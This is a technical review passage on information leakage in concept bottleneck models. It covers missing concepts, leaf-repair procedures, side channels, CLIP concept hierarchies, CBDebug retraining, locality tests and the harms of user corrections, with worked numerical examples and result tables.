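A missing concept can affect some images in a dataset much more than others, as dSprites shows. Each dSprites image contains a square, an ellipse or a heart. The label depends on size and rotation for squares and ellipses, but on horizontal and vertical position for hearts. Without the two position concepts, a label predictor can still classify every square and ellipse, but it has to guess among four equally common labels for each heart. Its expected accuracy is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%, almost exactly what Parisini and colleagues found. The remaining uncertainty about the label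 is 2 bits for each heart and zero for the other shapes, which averages to 0.67 bits per image. In an inspection tree, the hearts would form one leaf with very mixed labels.

Parisini and colleagues compared complete and incomplete concept sets on three datasets at three concept weights, and leakage was higher with the incomplete set in eight of the nine comparisons. They counted leakage as higher if both of their scores, CTL and ICL, rose significantly, or if one did and the other stayed about the same. At low and intermediate concept weights, leakage was significantly higher with the incomplete sets. At high weights, CTL was usually similar for both, but ICL was still higher with the incomplete sets. A high concept weight therefore reduces the effect of missing concepts but doesn't eliminate it.

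At those high weights, leakage had little effect on accuracy. On the incomplete datasets, soft models scored 79.9%, 68.2% and 67.5%, while hard models scored 78.7%, 70.1% and 65.3%. Leakage did not recover most of the missing information, so a designer who needs to regain the lost accuracy has to add the missing concepts or accept much more leakage.

Adding concepts does not always reduce leakage. A concept unrelated to the label leaves H(y | c) unchanged, and its predicted value gives information another way through the bottleneck. In the 2021 experiment with random concepts, the advantage of soft over hard values grew with each larger concept set.

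It is worth checking that the concept set is incomplete before collecting new concepts. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a flexible predictor does well where the linear one fails, the linear predictor is too simple. If none does well, concepts are probably missing, although the label may also be hard to predict from the input itself. An ordinary network trained on the same inputs gives an idea of the achievable accuracy.

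They conclude that a concept-based model does not suit the task with that dataset if no more annotated concepts are available. This seems too strict. A hard model with lower accuracy may be good enough for some uses, and examining a leaky leaf can help identify which concept to collect.

### Repairing a leaky leaf

For future work, Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest combining their tree with methods that discover new concepts, and optimising the search separately for each decision path. Wang and Paschke (2026) tested a related idea in *Concept Flow Models*, choosing different concepts for each node of a tree, but they did not use measured leakage to decide where new concepts were needed.

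The following procedure is therefore based on the definition of leakage and the checks described earlier, and its effectiveness is a matter for experiment:

1. Rank the leaves by weighted gain, (n_t / N) · IG_t, using photographs that trained neither the concept predictor nor the tree.
2. Compare photographs on the two sides of the soft split, looking at one species at a time.
3. Name a difference that a person can recognise.
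4. Annotate it for the photographs in that leaf, and check whether the soft split still gains information once the new concept is known.
5. If the gain disappears, annotate the other photographs, retrain the concept predictor and rebuild the tree.
6. Measure the gain again on photographs that nobody examined while choosing the concept.

Suppose a leaf holds 400 of 4,000 photographs, 200 each of species A and B, all with a solid breast. A soft split on "solid breast" puts 166 of A and 54 of B above its threshold. The split gains 0.24 bits. Because the leaf holds a tenth of the photographs, it contributes 0.024 bits to the model's total, more than any other leaf.

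An annotator looks through the photographs of species A and notices that many of the birds below the threshold have a barred back. The annotator then records the back pattern of all 400 birds.

| Back | Species | Photographs | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | 180 | 162 |
| Plain | B | 20 | 18 |
| Barred | A | 20 | 4 |
| Barred | B | 180 | 36 |

Among the birds of species A, 16 of the 34 below the threshold have a barred back, compared with 4 of the 166 above it. Comparing all the birds above the threshold with all those below would have been less useful, because every visible difference between the two species would have stood out.

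The table also shows that the back pattern accounts for the whole gain. Among plain-backed birds, 90% of each species fall above the threshold, and among barred birds 20% of each do, so the soft split gains nothing once the back pattern is known. If the annotator had instead recorded a feature unrelated to both the species and the soft value, the split would still have gained 0.24 bits, and the search would have had to continue.

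The new concept is also more useful than the leakage was. A split on the true back pattern gains 0.53 bits and classifies 360 of the 400 birds correctly (90%), compared with 312 (78%) for the soft split.

This check works only if someone annotates each photograph separately. The cleaned bird data gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so any concept that differs between A and B separates them perfectly. Once such a concept is added, the soft split gains nothing, whatever the concept predictor was responding to. Adding head colour would complete the concept set for the two woodpeckers, but it would not prove that the leaked information was head colour.

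After retraining, the measurement has to cover all the leaves that replace the old one. "Barred back" is now on their paths, so its probability can also leak. Each new leaf has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If soft splits there gain 0.02 bits on average, the contribution to the total falls from 0.024 to 0.002 bits. The share of uncertainty that leakage removes also falls, from 24% to about 4%, so purer leaves are not the only reason for the drop. Retraining the old model with several random seeds would show whether ordinary variation could produce such a drop.

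Ranking by gain misses leaves where a concept is missing but the soft values do not help, such as the one on path 6 of the small digit tree. Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed concept discovery for such groups. Ranking leaves by their remaining uncertainty, (n / N) · H(y in the leaf), would find these leaves.

### Exclusive groups and finer concepts

Some concepts exclude one another, such as "length: small", "length: medium" and "length: large". If the model treats the three as separate yes-or-no concepts, their hard values have eight possible combinations and can carry up to 3 bits. If it treats them as one group and sets only the most probable to 1, the values have only three possible combinations and can carry at most 1.58 bits. With soft values, the probabilities in a group must add up to 1, so the model can vary two numbers freely instead of three.

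Grouping therefore leaves somewhat less room for leakage, requires no extra annotation and prevents contradictory predictions, such as calling a digit both small and large. But the remaining numbers can still reveal where a digit falls within its range. A digit just long enough to count as large might get 0.6 for "large" and 0.4 for "medium", while a much longer one gets 0.98 and 0.02. Ragkousis and Parbhoo grouped the concepts in their digit and patient data but did not test the same concepts ungrouped, so their results do not show how much grouping helps.

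Groups also allow a small improvement to the inspection tree. If the path to a leaf requires "length: large" to be true, then "small" and "medium" are false for every digit in the leaf. Their probabilities can be soft too, because any information they add must go beyond the true concepts. If the path requires "large" to be false, the other two still vary, so they must stay hard.

Dividing a concept more finely gives names to some of the information that would otherwise leak. In the patient data, the concept "moderate" combines organ-failure scores of 2 and 3. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with a score of 2 die, and 30 of 100 with a score of 3. In the combined group, 20% die, so the uncertainty about whether a patient dies is 0.72 bits. Knowing the exact score reduces it to an average of 0.68 bits. Combining the scores therefore hides about 0.05 bits, which a soft "moderate" could partly reveal.

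Here the finer concept would require no extra annotation, because software calculates the scores from recorded measurements. Human annotators, however, may agree that a breast is spotted but disagree about whether it is lightly or heavily spotted, and errors in the annotations can create apparent leakage. Each finer concept also has fewer training examples. Using five levels instead of three for each of six organ systems raises the number of possible combinations from 729 to 15,625, and a large minimum leaf size may stop the tree from using many of the new distinctions.

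At the extreme, a designer could add a concept for each species, such as "is a red-bellied woodpecker". The set would be complete and nothing could leak under the working definition, but the concepts would explain nothing. For much the same reason, Wang and Paschke remove proposed concepts that contain a class name.

### Predicting concepts in sequence and adding a side channel

Ordinary concept predictors estimate each concept separately from the photograph. If crests and wing bars always occur together in the training data, a blurred photograph of a bird may get a probability of 0.5 for each. Rounding these values separately can then predict a crest but no wing bar, a combination that the label predictor never received in training.

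In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts hard concepts one after another:

p(c₁, c₂, c₃ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂)

Once the model has chosen "crest", it uses that choice to predict "wing bar". The relation between the concepts therefore reaches the label predictor without soft values. User corrections are slow because, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, the model responds to each one by drawing many possible combinations of the other concepts and weighting them by how well they fit the correction.

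A sequence of hard concepts cannot supply a concept missing from the set, so Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel of unnamed hard values. During training, the model can use this channel to encode information that the named concepts leave out, instead of distorting a named concept such as "solid breast" to carry it.

With a side channel, the named concepts may leak less, but the label predictor may use just as much unnamed information as before. Measurements of leakage should therefore cover the concepts and the side channel s together, using I(y; ĉ, s | c), because a low I(y; ĉ | c) alone would be misleading.

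A channel of m binary values can carry at most m bits. Two values would be enough to replace the missing position concepts for the hearts in dSprites, but eight would have 256 combinations, enough to identify all 200 bird species without any named concepts. H(y | c), measured leaf by leaf, gives a rough estimate of how many bits a channel needs to carry.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the information in side channels is difficult to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on the channel so heavily that it bypasses the bottleneck, and they say there is still no general way to interpret unknown concepts and include them safely in high-risk uses. A side channel needs no annotation, but someone still has to find out what it contains. Adding its values to the inspection tree as extra inputs could help, since the tree would show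 which leaves depend on them. A separate test is needed to check whether corrections still work in a model with a side channel.

### Modelling how concepts vary together

Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed stochastic concept bottleneck models in 2024 to avoid the slow process of predicting concepts one after another. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution for the logits of all the concepts, including how strongly each pair varies together. Correcting one concept then updates the others in a single calculation.

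For example, suppose the logits for "crest" and "wing bar" both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If a user's correction raises the crest logit to 2, the expected wing-bar logit rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which raises the wing-bar probability from 0.5 to 0.83. If the bird has a wing bar, one correction has improved both predictions. For an unusual bird with a crest and no wing bar, the same correction makes the wing-bar prediction worse.

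Such models need no new annotations, because they learn the correlations from the existing ones. They can make predictions more consistent, but they do not complete an incomplete concept set. They also change what a concept value means, since the value for "wing bar" now depends partly on the crest. This dependence is leakage between concepts only if it is stronger than the dependence between the true concepts.

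Dominici and colleagues proposed another approach in 2024, which learns a causal graph of the concepts so that correcting one concept can also change those that depend on it. Parisini and colleagues think such methods are useful in some cases, but that when a model fails to learn the relations between concepts, a better network for predicting them is usually enough.

### Giving each decision only a few concepts

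Many recent models avoid human annotation by using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a phrase into another list of the same length. These models use the similarity between the two lists as the concept value. A designer can therefore add a concept by writing a phrase such as "pointed ears".

With enough phrases, however, their meaning stops mattering. Let z be the embedding of an image, with d numbers, and let C be a table with one row for each of R phrases. The label predictor receives the concept values s = Cz. If the table contains d independent rows, a matrix C⁺ exists that recovers the embedding, z = C⁺s. A linear label predictor W that uses the embedding can then be replaced by one that uses the concepts:

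Wz = (WC⁺)s

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and one phrase gives their sum while another gives their difference. Adding the two concept values and halving gives the first number, and subtracting them and halving gives the second. The values for any two independent phrases would also be enough to recover both numbers. Wang and Paschke used a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 numbers, so 512 independent phrases can pass on the entire embedding, whatever the phrases mean.

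Each independent phrase exposes one more direction of the embedding until all of them are exposed, so leakage increases as the number of concepts approaches the embedding dimension. But serious leakage starts well before that point. Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary flat model, which uses all its concepts at once, still reached 84.0% accuracy with 32 phrases and 89.8% with 64.

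Their Concept Flow Model replaces the flat bottleneck with a tree of classes. They build and use it as follows:

- They average the CLIP embeddings of the training images in each class and repeatedly merge the most similar classes. Removing branches that separate classes poorly leaves a smaller tree, with four internal nodes in most of the experiments. A language model names the groups, such as "Animal" and "Vehicle".
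- A language model proposes concepts for each class. Each node collects the proposals for the classes below it, and a regression that favours few concepts selects the most useful ones.
- Each node computes a weighted sum of its own concept values and turns the result into a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities on its path, multiplied by a learned correction for that class.

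For a photograph of a cat, the first node uses concepts such as "fur texture" to choose the animal branch. Later nodes use "pointed ears" and "rounded facial whisker pads". A flat model in the same comparison used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for the cat.

This tree differs from an inspection tree, where each split tests one concept and the gain can be read directly. It also does not isolate the concepts completely, because concepts in one branch can affect whether the model predicts a class in another. Suppose, ignoring the learned corrections, that the model gives "animal" a probability of 0.45 and, within that branch, gives "cat" 0.9, so "cat" scores 0.41. If the vehicle node divides its 0.55 equally between "car" and "truck", each scores 0.28 and the model predicts "cat". If that node instead gives 0.9 to "truck", then "truck" scores 0.50 and the model predicts "truck".

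Wang and Paschke argue that a model with m nodes needs about m times as many random concepts as a flat model to keep the classes separable, because each node must solve its own problem with its own concepts. Their experiments mostly support this. With 64 random phrases, a flat model scored 89.8%, while a hierarchy that divided the phrases among four nodes scored 76.0%. That is an average of 16 phrases per node, and a flat model with 16 phrases scored 76.9% in the same tests. With 60 random phrases, increasing the number of nodes from one to nine reduced accuracy from 88.4% to 54.1%.

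The next table compares the hierarchy with LaBo, a flat model whose concepts also come from a language model. Both models had the same total number of concepts on each dataset. The last column gives the average number of concepts each model used to predict a class.

| Dataset | Flat, named concepts | Hierarchy, named concepts | Flat, random phrases | Hierarchy, random phrases | Concepts used, flat and hierarchy |
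|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 76.5% | 58 and 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 184 and 55 |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 84.6% | 84.6% | 79.2% | 72.8% | 191 and 46 |
| Birds | 65.1% | 65.7% | 52.2% | 47.1% | 358 and 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 64.9% | 369 and 92 |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 69.6% | 868 and 339 |

The problem with flat models is clearest in the ImageNet row, where random phrases worked as well as named concepts with 1,000 phrases and a 512-dimensional embedding. The hierarchy matched the flat model's accuracy with fewer concepts per class, and it lost more accuracy than the flat model did when the phrases were random.

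The hierarchy reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. With random phrases, it still reached 64.9% accuracy on TinyImageNet, more than 90% of its accuracy with named concepts. Accuracy with random phrases is only an indirect sign of leakage, because a phrase without annotations has no true value c, so I(y; ĉ | c) cannot be calculated. Annotating the selected concepts on a few hundred photographs would make it possible to measure leakage directly.

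A simpler way to restrict a flat model is to penalise it for using many concepts. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke applied such a penalty to the hierarchy and to another flat model until each used about five concepts per class. The hierarchy scored 90.7% and the flat model 85.9%. This is good evidence that arranging concepts in a hierarchy helps when the number of concepts has to be small.

Accuracy depends on how the classes are arranged and which concepts are chosen. On TinyImageNet, a random hierarchy scored 60.4%, compared with 71.2% for a CLIP-based one. On CIFAR-10, choosing the phrases most similar to the images gave 83.8%, compared with 92.3% for the regression, apparently because many of the similar phrases were redundant. With a fixed number of concepts, deeper trees were less accurate because each node had fewer concepts. The design also assumes that each class belongs in one place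 in the tree, which will not suit every task.

A concept's value also does not always mean what its name suggests. In a correct prediction of bowling, one of the strongest concepts was "colored cue ball markings", which belongs to billiards. For a weightlifting exercise called the clean and jerk, the model used "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean". The tree still helps readers find uncertain decisions, such as a split of 69% for "Everyday Objects & Apparel" and 31% for "Structures & Vehicles" in one misclassified image.

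### Removing unwanted concepts and retraining

Sometimes a concept set includes concepts that should not affect the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model trained on it may use "beach" or "forest" to classify a bird. An expert can delete those concepts, but the remaining ones may carry the same information.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found that deleting concepts is often not enough. When they removed background concepts and retrained a model in the usual way, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its most important concepts. Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data.

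It first records how strongly each deleted concept was active in each photograph. A classifier then learns to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled data, the photograph gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind appear against their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so their weight is 25 / 47.5 = 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so their weight is 10. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

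Finally, CBDebug mixes images of the deleted concepts into some training photographs, mostly those with low weights. For example, it may add bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water while keeping the label "waterbird".

Deleting a predictive concept without reweighting can make leakage worse because it raises H(y | c). Reweighting makes the deleted information useless for predicting the label in the training data, so the label predictor is less likely to learn to recover it from other concepts.

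Enouen and Galhotra tested PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are phrases scored by CLIP. They asked six people to choose which concepts to delete. MetaShift is another dataset with misleading backgrounds. The figures give accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and dataset | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
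|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug had the best average in every row, but the results varied a lot. The 51.9% result has a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting without the mixed images did slightly better in that case, at 55.6%. When a language model chose which concepts to delete, worst-group accuracy on the CelebA face dataset rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

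These experiments measured accuracy, not leakage. For Post-hoc CBM, Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the linear layer, so the remaining concept values held the same information and only the layer's use of it changed. They retrained all of PIP-Net, so its concept values could also change. The method also depends on the expert's choices, and it cannot delete a concept for one class while keeping it for another.

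### Comparing the choices

The entries on missing concepts, the hierarchy and CBDebug have experimental support. Most of the others follow from how each design works.

| Choice | Leakage | Accuracy | Annotation cost | Meaning of each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing concept | Lowers the ceiling if the concept helps predict the label | Usually rises | One new label per photograph | Unchanged for the others, which have less reason to carry it |
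| Use exclusive groups | Slightly less room | Little change expected | None | Clearer, because contradictions are impossible |
| Divide concepts more finely | Less hidden variation within each concept | Can rise if there is enough data | None for calculated concepts, high for human judgements | More precise, if annotators agree |
| Predict hard concepts in sequence | Only through errors | Limited by the named concepts | None | Partly depends on earlier concepts |
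| Add a side channel | Can move out of the named concepts into the channel | Can rise | None, but someone must interpret the channel | Named concepts may be cleaner; the channel has no name |
| Model correlations | Not removed | Can improve after corrections | None | Partly depends on related concepts |
| Use a hierarchy of concepts | Less accuracy from random phrases | About the same as a flat model | None, but the phrases need checking | Easier to trace, though names can still be wrong |
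| Delete concepts and retrain with CBDebug | Not measured | Worst group improves; the average may fall | One decision per concept | Fewer background concepts among the most important |

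## Testing whether concepts keep their meaning

A concept value keeps its meaning if it depends on the feature it is named after and if the label predictor uses it as a person would. Leakage and other faults can break either condition, and each test below detects only some of these faults.

### Concept accuracy and calibration

The simplest test compares rounded predictions with the annotations. It misses any information that rounding removes, and it makes predictors of rare concepts look better than they are. If 5% of birds have a crest, a predictor that always outputs "no crest" is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is 50% for this predictor, the same as for random guessing.

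A high concept AUC doesn't show that the label depends on the concepts in a sensible way. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a hybrid model, which has a side channel alongside its concepts, reached a mean concept AUC of 94.5% on the full set of 112 bird concepts, compared with 89.8% for a standard jointly trained model. But it responded poorly when users corrected its concepts.

A calibration test sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of photographs that have the concept. A model can pass this test even with the largest possible leakage. Suppose annotators judge each photograph separately and record a solid breast in 90% of the photographs of species A and 70% of those of species B. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B is perfectly calibrated, even within each species, but its output always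 identifies the species. If the two species are equally common, knowing the true concept leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about the species, while knowing the predicted probability leaves none.

### Whether a concept depends on the right part of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, test where in the image a prediction comes from. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A predictor respects locality if changes outside that region leave its output alone. They measure this in three ways:

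- An adversarial search alters pixels outside the region to change the concept's probability as much as possible. They call the result "locality leakage", although it does not involve the label.
- A comparison between images with the same true concept value records the largest difference in predicted probability.
- A masking test blacks out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compares the effects.

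For the adversarial search, Raman and colleagues made images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. They chose each shape independently, so the shape at one position did not help predict the shape at another. Seven-layer concept predictors reached perfect concept accuracy but relied on the wrong pixels. Changes outside the local region could shift the average concept probability by more than 0.9. Because such a search can produce images that would not occur in practice, the researchers also penalised large changes. The average score fell, but they could still find slightly altered images with a score near 1.

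The masking test is more realistic. On the bird photographs, blacking out the relevant part changed a concept's probability by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. The model still predicted a bird's tail colour when the tail was hidden, probably from the head or body. As with leg colour, the species-level labels in the bird data encourage this shortcut.

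Raman and colleagues recommend smaller networks, training data with more combinations of concepts, and richer concept representations such as concept embeddings. The evidence for embeddings is weak on the bird images. Masking the relevant part changed the concept embedding model's probabilities by 0.035, and masking irrelevant parts changed them by 0.034, so the model was less sensitive to masking overall but not more selectively sensitive to the relevant part. The evidence for more varied training data is stronger. With half of the available concept combinations in the training set, the second measure fell to 0.06 on the drawn shapes and 0.14 on both photographic datasets.

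That second measure is close to what an inspection tree uses, since a soft split also needs probabilities that vary among photographs with the same true concept. But the measure records only the largest difference, so one unusual photograph can dominate it, and it doesn't show whether the variation reveals the species.

A model can pass the locality test and still leak information about the species, as the woodpecker model does if it uses only pixels from the breast but responds to orange dots there. A predictor that infers tail colour from the head fails the test, but it leaks nothing about the label if the true concepts already determine the label. Concepts that cover the whole image pass automatically, because no pixels lie outside their region.

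### Correcting one, several and all concepts

Correction tests examine the label predictor as well as the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, compare the average label loss after a user corrects a set of concepts S with the loss before any correction:

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before

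A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse. Correcting one concept at a time shows which corrections do this. Correcting all of them gives the endpoint, which the intervention score also uses. Most users will correct only a few concepts. With 50 concepts there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so researchers usually correct them in random order and plot the average accuracy. This average can rise even when accuracy falls for some orders, and accuracy for a single order can rise even when the labels of some photographs become wrong.

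Partial corrections can also make a correct label wrong when nothing leaks. In the earlier crest and wing-bar example, birds with both features or neither are species A, and birds with exactly one are species B. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird with both features, and a hard concept predictor misses both. The label predictor receives "neither" and correctly predicts A. If the user corrects only the crest, the label changes to B. Correcting the wing bar too restores A. The concept set is complete and the label predictor follows the correct rule, so a harmful partial correction does not prove leakage.

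### Photographs unlike the training data

A model may respond well to corrections on ordinary photographs but fail on noisy ones. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* attributes this failure, which it calls leakage poisoning, to leaked information that helps on familiar inputs but becomes misleading on unfamiliar ones. Corrections don't remove this information.

Correcting every concept in a standard soft model leaves only zeros and ones, so the label predictor receives the same input however noisy the photograph was. In a concept embedding model, the corrected vector still depends on the noisy photograph. In the experiments, salt-and-pepper noise turned random pixels black or white. With every concept corrected, the standard model was equally accurate on noisy and clean photographs, but the embedding model was clearly less accurate on the noisy ones.

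The proposed remedy is MixCEM, the mixture of concept embeddings model described earlier. It shrinks the input-dependent part of each vector when the concept predictor is uncertain. During training it also drops that part at random, and an extra loss trains it to predict the correct label from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. With a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM scored 74.5% on clean photographs, the ordinary embedding model 74.4% and the standard model 56.5%. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM scored 29.7% and the embedding model 24.1%. Both scores are low, but MixCEM made better use of corrections on noisy photographs in every dataset.

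The study also set a useful minimum standard. After a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard, but not on CIFAR-10 and not consistently on a dataset of faces, perhaps because the concept annotations there are noisy.

A test on shifted data covers only the shifts someone thought to try. MixCEM's protection depends on the concept predictor becoming less certain on unfamiliar photographs, so a confident mistake lets the misleading information through. If noise makes a concept unreadable to the expert as well, the expert can't correct the model's prediction of it.

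### The case for benign leakage

In a 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. If the concept set is incomplete, a model needs information from outside the concepts to be as accurate as the input allows. The argument depends on a large loss of accuracy being unacceptable, which will not be true for every use.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They divide each concept's representation into a part c̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a residual rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With r for all the residuals together, the conditions are

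Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, all other representations) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | all other true concepts)

The right-hand side of the first condition is the maximum possible leakage, so sufficiency requires the residual to leak as much information about the label as the missing concepts allow. Localisation requires the replaceable part to contribute as much information about the label as the true concept does. If the residual already contained a copy of the concept, replacing c̄ᵢ would have little effect.

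To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction loss to joint training:

L_int = average label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value

Under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. The paper does not prove the same for localisation, but suggests that networks tend towards it because using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere. As evidence, it reports that when an ordinary network was trained with L_int and no concept loss, the 22 neurons chosen for corrections came to track their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%.

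The main experiment used seven of the 28 groups of bird attributes, for a total of 22 concepts. It compared an independently trained model with a hybrid model that had 500 unnamed values and was trained with the full-correction loss.

| | Hybrid model with full-correction loss | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45, for a different random seed |

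The last row shows how many of the five largest weights for each species fall on the same concepts. Without the full-correction loss, the hybrid model shared an average of only 2.01 of the five. The hybrid model also kept improving as users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid model should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

The weights don't show how much the unnamed values matter. Five hundred small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones. Doubling an unnamed value and halving its weight also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the ranking by weight partly reflects an arbitrary scale. Something other than the 22 concepts must account for most of the 25.7-point difference in accuracy. Shuffling the unnamed values between photographs while leaving the concepts in place would show how many predictions depend on the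 unnamed values.

The paper also says that even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions when concepts are missing. This seems wrong for an independent model with hard concepts. Missing concepts make its predictions less accurate, but the concepts it does have still fully determine them.

The result is strong evidence that corrections can still work in a model with a side channel, but weaker evidence about leakage inside the named values, because the hybrid model has 500 other places to hold the extra information. The jointly trained soft models tested on animal photographs with only nine concepts had no side channel. With the full-correction loss, they beat independent models before any correction, but their accuracy initially fell as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

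### How corrections can still do harm

Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when both conditions nearly hold. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, and the earlier paper had already said that benign leakage is necessary but not enough for useful corrections.

A numerical version uses one known concept c and one missing concept u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is y = c + 10u. The concept predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Its residual z is 0 if the predicted concept equals u, and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can therefore recover u from the predicted concept and z.

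| | Concept value | Residual z | Inferred u | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction fixes c, but the comparison that gave the right u now gives the wrong one, so the error grows from 1 to 10. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Increasing the 10 in the label formula increases the harm without limit.

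But correction leaves the share of wrong labels at 1%. The harm is unlimited only because it is measured in squared error, which grows with how far off a prediction is. If a bird classifier uses a hard concept that is wrong 1% of the time, correcting that concept can change at most 1% of the labels. Training with the full-correction loss also wouldn't favour this residual, because a residual that stored u would make every corrected prediction right. The theorem proves that the two conditions give no guarantee, but experiments are needed to measure how much correction harms trained models.

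For those experiments, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from 312 bird attributes. They trained three hybrid models on each set and tested them on the same 512 random correction orders. In the models trained without either special loss, correcting every concept raised the average label loss by 0.0198. In those trained with the full-correction loss, correcting every concept lowered the average label loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still included at least one partly corrected state that was worse than no correction.

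Their remedy is a second loss, which penalises harmful steps:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before that correction)

Training samples a few such steps for each batch of photographs. The penalty updates the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictor, which might otherwise lower the penalty by distorting its concepts. With both losses, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed near 78% in all three models. The concept predictions were slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 0.146, compared with 0.141 for ordinary training.

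These percentages make the harm look larger than it was, because an order counted as harmful if any intermediate state raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. With the full-correction loss alone, the largest rise in the loss averaged 0.0054, or a typical fall of about 0.5% in the probability given to the correct species. Adding the penalty reduced that average to 0.0004. A few photographs could still be seriously harmed even when the averages are this small, so anyone deciding whether to allow corrections should also count the labels that change from right to wrong.

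Harm was greater when the chosen concepts left more uncertainty about the species. This supports adding missing concepts even in a model trained with both losses. The penalty needs care when a label depends on combinations of concepts, because it can penalise the correct rule, as it would in the crest and wing-bar example.

### When a correction meets a soft split

A mixed tree's soft splits use the same values that users correct, a problem that a side channel avoids. The invented tree from earlier predicts B for red-headed birds without a solid breast. If the breast is solid, a sub-tree predicts A when the probability of "solid breast" is above 0.775, and B otherwise.

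Suppose a bird of species B has a solid breast, but the predictor gives it a probability of only 0.40. This rounds to 0, and the tree correctly predicts B. The user notices the solid breast and changes the concept to 1, which sends the bird to the solid-breast leaf. If the 1 also replaces the probability in the sub-tree, it exceeds the 0.775 threshold there, and the tree wrongly predicts A even though the concept is now correct.

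The ten training photographs in that leaf indicate how common this could be. All ten show a solid breast, so suppose the user enters 1 for each.

| Treatment of the user's 1 | Correct for species A | Correct for species B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| It chooses the leaf and replaces the probability | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| It chooses the leaf, but the sub-tree keeps the probability | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

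Nine of these ten entries only confirm what the model had already predicted, yet replacing the probability results in four fewer correct labels overall. The sub-tree should therefore keep the probability, which is safer but makes the correction less useful. If the predictor misses a solid breast, its probability is below 0.5 and therefore below 0.775, so a bird of species A with a probability of 0.45 would be labelled B both before and after the correction.

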